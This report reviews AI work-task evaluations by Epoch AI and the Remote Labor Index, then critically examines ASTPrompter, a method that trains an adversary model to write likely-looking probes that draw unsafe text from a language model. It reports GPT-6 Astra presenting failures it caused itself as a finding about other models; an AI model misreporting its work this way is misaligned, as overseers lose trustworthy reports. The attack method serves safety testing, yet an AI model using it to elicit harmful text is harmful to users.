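Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both the interview study and the GPQA analysis, so the agreement between the two is not very surprising. Epoch AI offers a more independent check, because its staff have tested models on tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders checked each model's work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and the model's score was the share it met.

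In the second round, in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task. Someone choosing between the two leaders by the index would have missed Fable 5.2's advantage on work like Epoch's.

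This is good evidence for what the interviewees said, but it comes from one employer and few tasks. If the November round also had about 11 tasks, a 17-point gap in the average is about 187 points in total, and two or three tasks on which one model did very badly could account for most of it. The index was a poor guide in November but a fair one in October, when Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were 2 points apart on it and both averaged 65% on the tasks.

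Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading a score of 65% as nearly two thirds of the way to automation. The requirements a model meets may be the easy ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, so low that 22% of runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

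Tests of this kind can also be shared benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The index comes much closer to what the product teams wanted, though a firm would still need to know how models do on its own kind of project.

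Epoch's test has already led to one decision in a model's favour. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work.

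## How does ASTPrompter look for likely failures of a language model?

ASTPrompter applies the idea of adaptive stress testing to text. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulation for the failures most likely to happen in real use. Hardy and colleagues cite two papers as its source, both co-written by Kochenderfer and one of them about autonomous vehicles.

### The likeliest crash

Suppose a safety engineer uses a simulator to find out how a self-driving car could hit a pedestrian. The engineer could easily cause a crash by making the pedestrian sprint out from behind a van just as the camera fails, but would learn little from it because this will almost never happen. A crash in which the pedestrian steps out slightly early and the camera misjudges the distance by a metre is much more urgent to fix because it is more likely.

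The simulator can calculate how much more likely the ordinary crash is than the freak one. Suppose each crash takes three steps, and the simulator assigns a probability to what the pedestrian and the camera do at each step. If the probabilities for the ordinary crash are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they multiply to 0.02, the probability of the whole sequence. If those for the freak crash are 0.01, 0.5 and 0.01, its probability is 0.00005, so the ordinary crash is 400 times more likely.

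Random simulation would also find ordinary crashes, but slowly. Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that engineers need a statistically significant collection of failures to identify the different kinds and estimate how often they occur. If the car crashes in one run in a million, collecting 100 crashes takes about 100 million runs.

Adaptive stress testing speeds this up with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program controls the pedestrian and the camera errors, while the car's software stays fixed. It gets a large reward for a crash, a smaller one for coming close, and more reward for probable steps than for improbable ones. Over many runs, it learns to cause crashes through plausible events.

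Kochenderfer doesn't think simulation can prove a system safe, however many runs engineers do. The results can only support a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough). If the simulator is unrealistic, engineers may also badly misjudge the risk. He therefore wants a limited deployment to follow the simulations. His example is the driverless taxi company Waymo, which drove many miles in places like San Francisco and expanded gradually.

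### How surprising is a text?

To apply this to language, Hardy and colleagues needed a measure of how likely a piece of text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so it can score text that someone else wrote. *Perplexity* turns the probabilities of the *n* tokens in a text into one number:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

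If a two-token text has probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16, or 4. This is the same perplexity as picking from four equally likely tokens each time. With probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, the perplexity is 100. Researchers often report the natural logarithm, which is 1.39 for the first text and 4.61 for the second. On this scale, an increase of about 0.7 doubles the perplexity.

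Many automated red-teaming methods ignore perplexity and try only to raise the attack success rate, the share of probes that lead to unsafe output. They often produce odd or nonsensical text. Hardy and colleagues argue that likely probes matter more because they are harder to filter out, more apt to come up in innocent use, and more useful as examples for safety training. They base the last point on research by Tristan Thrush and others, who found a link between perplexity and how well a model learns from its training text. This link plausibly also holds for examples of what a model should *not* write, but that is an extrapolation.

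ASTPrompter measures a probe's perplexity with the model under test, so a "likely" probe is one that this model might well have written, even though a user might never write it. A model trained on web text is a reasonable guide to what appears on the web, but people talk to a chatbot differently. Very repetitive text can also have low perplexity, although few people would type it.

### Training the adversary

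ASTPrompter uses two language models. The *defender* is the model under test and never changes, while the *adversary* learns to write probes. They start from a harmless Reddit comment. The adversary adds a passage, the defender continues the text, and they keep taking turns. The text so far corresponds to the situation on the road in the driving example, the adversary's passage to the pedestrian's next step, and unsafe output to the crash.

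The adversary's reward has three parts:

*R* = α·*U*(*y*) + ζ·*U*(*a*, *y*) + γ·log *p*(*a* | *s*) / *n*

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is the probe, *n* is its length in tokens, and *y* is the defender's output. *U* is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be unsafe, and the Greek letters are weights.

The first part rewards unsafe output. The second rewards an unsafe combination of probe and reply, since the two can be harmful together even if each is harmless alone. The third is the negative of the probe's log perplexity, so it is higher for likely probes. If two probes lead to equally unsafe text, one with a perplexity of 4 earns a higher reward than one with a perplexity of 100.

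The second part was essential. In experiments with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, removing it cut the defender's mean toxicity from 0.331 to 0.051, barely above the 0.035 for an untrained adversary. Hardy and colleagues think the defender's failures alone were too rare for the adversary to learn from. But this part also rewards the adversary for writing toxic text itself. With the full reward, whole exchanges had a mean toxicity of 0.853, far above the defender's 0.331, so the adversary was clearly supplying much of the toxicity, and many of its probes must have been far less innocent than the crossword question about a pigeon.

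To train the adversary, ASTPrompter has it write two probes for the same text. The defender continues both, and the reward determines which probe is better. Identity Preference Optimization then makes the better probe more probable relative to the worse one. This method aims for a limited gap between them, which helps the adversary stay fluent. Developers use closely related methods to make chatbots helpful, but with people's preferences in place of this reward.

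The team generate new pairs throughout training, so the adversary learns from the defender's responses to its latest prompts. To prepare all the pairs in advance, they would have needed to know which prompts cause unsafe output, which is what red-teaming is meant to find out.

### From GPT-2 to Llama

The first version of the paper, from July 2024, tested GPT-2 models and scored their output with a toxicity classifier. The trained GPT-2 adversary drew toxic output from a GPT-2 defender 33.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for an untrained copy. Its probes were about as likely as the untrained copy's, with log perplexities of 3.095 and 3.082 respectively.

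The team then tested the adversary without the likelihood term. Mean defender toxicity rose from 0.331 to 0.736, and log perplexity rose from 3.095 to 3.971, which makes the perplexity 2.4 times as high. Favoring likely probes had therefore more than halved the toxicity that the adversary could draw out. Whether to keep the term depends on the purpose, and dropping it makes sense for someone who wants to know the worst a model can do.

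The current version came out in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a major conference on language processing. Hardy and colleagues added Allie Griffith as an author for this version. Their main defender is now Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and they also ran tests on Mistral 7B, Qwen 7B and TinyLlama. They replaced the toxicity classifier with Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe content in general.

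When ASTPrompter attacked Llama, 39.0% of Llama's outputs were unsafe. The rate was 7.4% for the best baseline, a copy of Llama fine-tuned on a public set of prompts known to produce toxic text. The other baselines were an untrained copy of Llama, a collection of human-written prompts, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method.

This is a large improvement, but results for the same pairing have varied between versions. In what appears to be an intermediate version, a Llama adversary got toxic output from Llama only 8.0% of the time, while the fine-tuned baseline managed 14.0%. The classifier has changed since then, and other details probably have too, so it's hard to say why the order reversed.

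Llama's developers had filtered its training data for unsafe content. The unsafe text Llama still produced was mostly implicit, such as stereotypes and misinformation without slurs or swearing, which a banned-word filter would miss.

The team also tested each adversary on defenders it had not trained against. Success depended mainly on the adversary, and the TinyLlama adversary's success rate stayed near that of an untrained model. Oddly, in the intermediate version of the paper, a TinyLlama adversary had drawn toxic output from another copy of TinyLlama 89% of the time. The current paper also gives two different figures for the Llama adversary against Llama, 0.227 in the transfer results and 0.425 in the main ones. The transfer results therefore deserve less confidence than the main comparison.

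### "2.1 times more likely" than what?

The abstract says that ASTPrompter's success rate is 5.1 times higher and that its inputs are 2.1 times more likely to occur. A reader would naturally assume that both figures refer to the same rival. The first is close to the comparison with the fine-tuned baseline, since 39.0 / 7.4 is 5.27. The perplexities show that the second must come from somewhere else:

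| Source of the probes | Mean log perplexity | Perplexity relative to ASTPrompter |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 3.067 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 3.527 | 0.87 |
| ASTPrompter | 3.667 | 1.00 |
| AdvPrompter | 4.415 | 2.11 |

The ratio of two perplexities in the table is *e* raised to the difference between their logarithms. AdvPrompter's perplexity is *e*^(4.415 − 3.667), or 2.11, times ASTPrompter's, which matches the abstract. But ASTPrompter's perplexity is about 15% higher than the fine-tuned baseline's. So ASTPrompter's probes were roughly five times as successful as the best baseline's and slightly less likely. That is still a good result, but it contradicts the paper's claim that probes from past methods have substantially higher perplexity.

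"2.1 times more likely" is also imprecise, because perplexity is an average per token. If every token in a 20-token probe is 2.1 times more likely, the whole probe is about 3 million times more likely.

### Failures as training examples

Hardy and colleagues ran a small trial to test whether developers could act on the failures they find. They paired passages by a trained adversary with passages that an untrained model had written from the same Reddit comments. They then trained GPT-2 to prefer the untrained model's passages and attacked this "hardened" defender with two adversaries and two sets of starting prompts.

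The defender's mean toxicity fell by 41% to 53% in the four tests. In two of them, it fell from 0.082 to 0.046 and from 0.160 to 0.076. The toxicity of the whole exchange fell much less in the same two tests, from 0.239 to 0.204 and from 0.494 to 0.436. This smaller drop is expected because the exchange includes the adversary's own text, which retraining the defender does not change.

The trial suggests that the failures are useful for safety training, at least for GPT-2. The team didn't train a second defender on high-perplexity attacks, so the trial doesn't show whether likely probes are more useful than unlikely ones. They also measured only toxicity, so the hardened model may have become worse at ordinary writing without their detecting it.

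### How reliable are the numbers?

The results come from a single random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) warns that common sets of harmful prompts, typically 100 to 500, are too small for reliable results. ASTPrompter's test set is larger, with about 930 Reddit comments before filtering. If each comment gave one independent output, a rate of 39.0% would have a standard error of only 1.6 percentage points.

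But that calculation doesn't account for random variation in training. A second adversary, trained the same way with a different seed, might do much better or worse, and the changes between versions make this a real concern. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single seed, but the repeated runs that BetterBench recommends would have helped.

Another weakness is that Llama Guard 3 both supplies the reward and judges the final results. An adversary that learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes would score well even if a person found the output harmless. Hardy and colleagues reply that Llama Guard is widely used and runs locally, and that their method works with any other scoring system. They also acknowledge that Llama Guard misses many things that affect whether a text is safe.

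This is a fair defence of using Llama Guard for training, but a different classifier or a few human readers could have checked the results. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes another study, in which researchers trained with an older Llama Guard and checked some of their results with a second classifier.

The team deliberately chose these defenders, all small by current standards, and attacked them as base models, which continue a text and have not had the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse. Hardy and colleagues cite recent research showing that safety matters from the first stage of training. This justifies testing base models, but it doesn't make them good stand-ins for finished products.

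The team acknowledge that someone could use the method to produce harmful text instead of preventing it. They suggest content warnings, screening with a classifier, and using the failures as training data. The last only helps if the developer retrains the model, and people who have already downloaded the old one can keep using it. But small base models already produce some toxic text without an adversary, so attacking them probably adds only modest danger.

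### Chatbots in use in 2026

The 39.0% was measured with an adversary that was looking for failures, so it doesn't estimate how often Llama-3.1 8B produces unsafe text in everyday use. Estimating that would require a realistic sample of what users write, the same requirement Kochenderfer sets for driving simulations. The figure also doesn't estimate the rate for the models most people use in 2026, which are much larger, have extensive safety training, and are often behind additional filters.

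The study gives developers a reason not to rely on perplexity filters alone, since an adversary can learn to write probes with low perplexity. They would have to run the search on a current chatbot to learn how serious the problem is there. The chatbot's maker is best placed to do this because the reward requires the probability that the defender assigns to each probe, which outsiders often can't get for a closed model. Outsiders could train an adversary on an open model and try it on the closed one, but the paper's mixed transfer results give little reason to expect that to work.

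Kochenderfer's laboratory, SISL, has since made the method easier to use. Its *Adaptive Stress Testing for Robust AI & Reinforcement Learning (ASTRA-RL)* documents a toolbox for researchers, engineers and safety teams testing language models. Users can replace individual parts, including the classifier, so they could train with one classifier and evaluate with another. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project to April 2025 and its latest recorded update to that September.

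The toolbox includes ASTPrompter's turn-taking procedure and three-part reward, but the code in SISL's *AST Problem* calculates likelihood from the probability of the whole probe, while the paper uses the average log-probability per token. For a 20-token probe with a perplexity of 4, the whole-probe probability is about one in a trillion, so the likelihood term has almost no effect on the reward. Anyone using this code to find *likely* failures would need to correct that calculation first.
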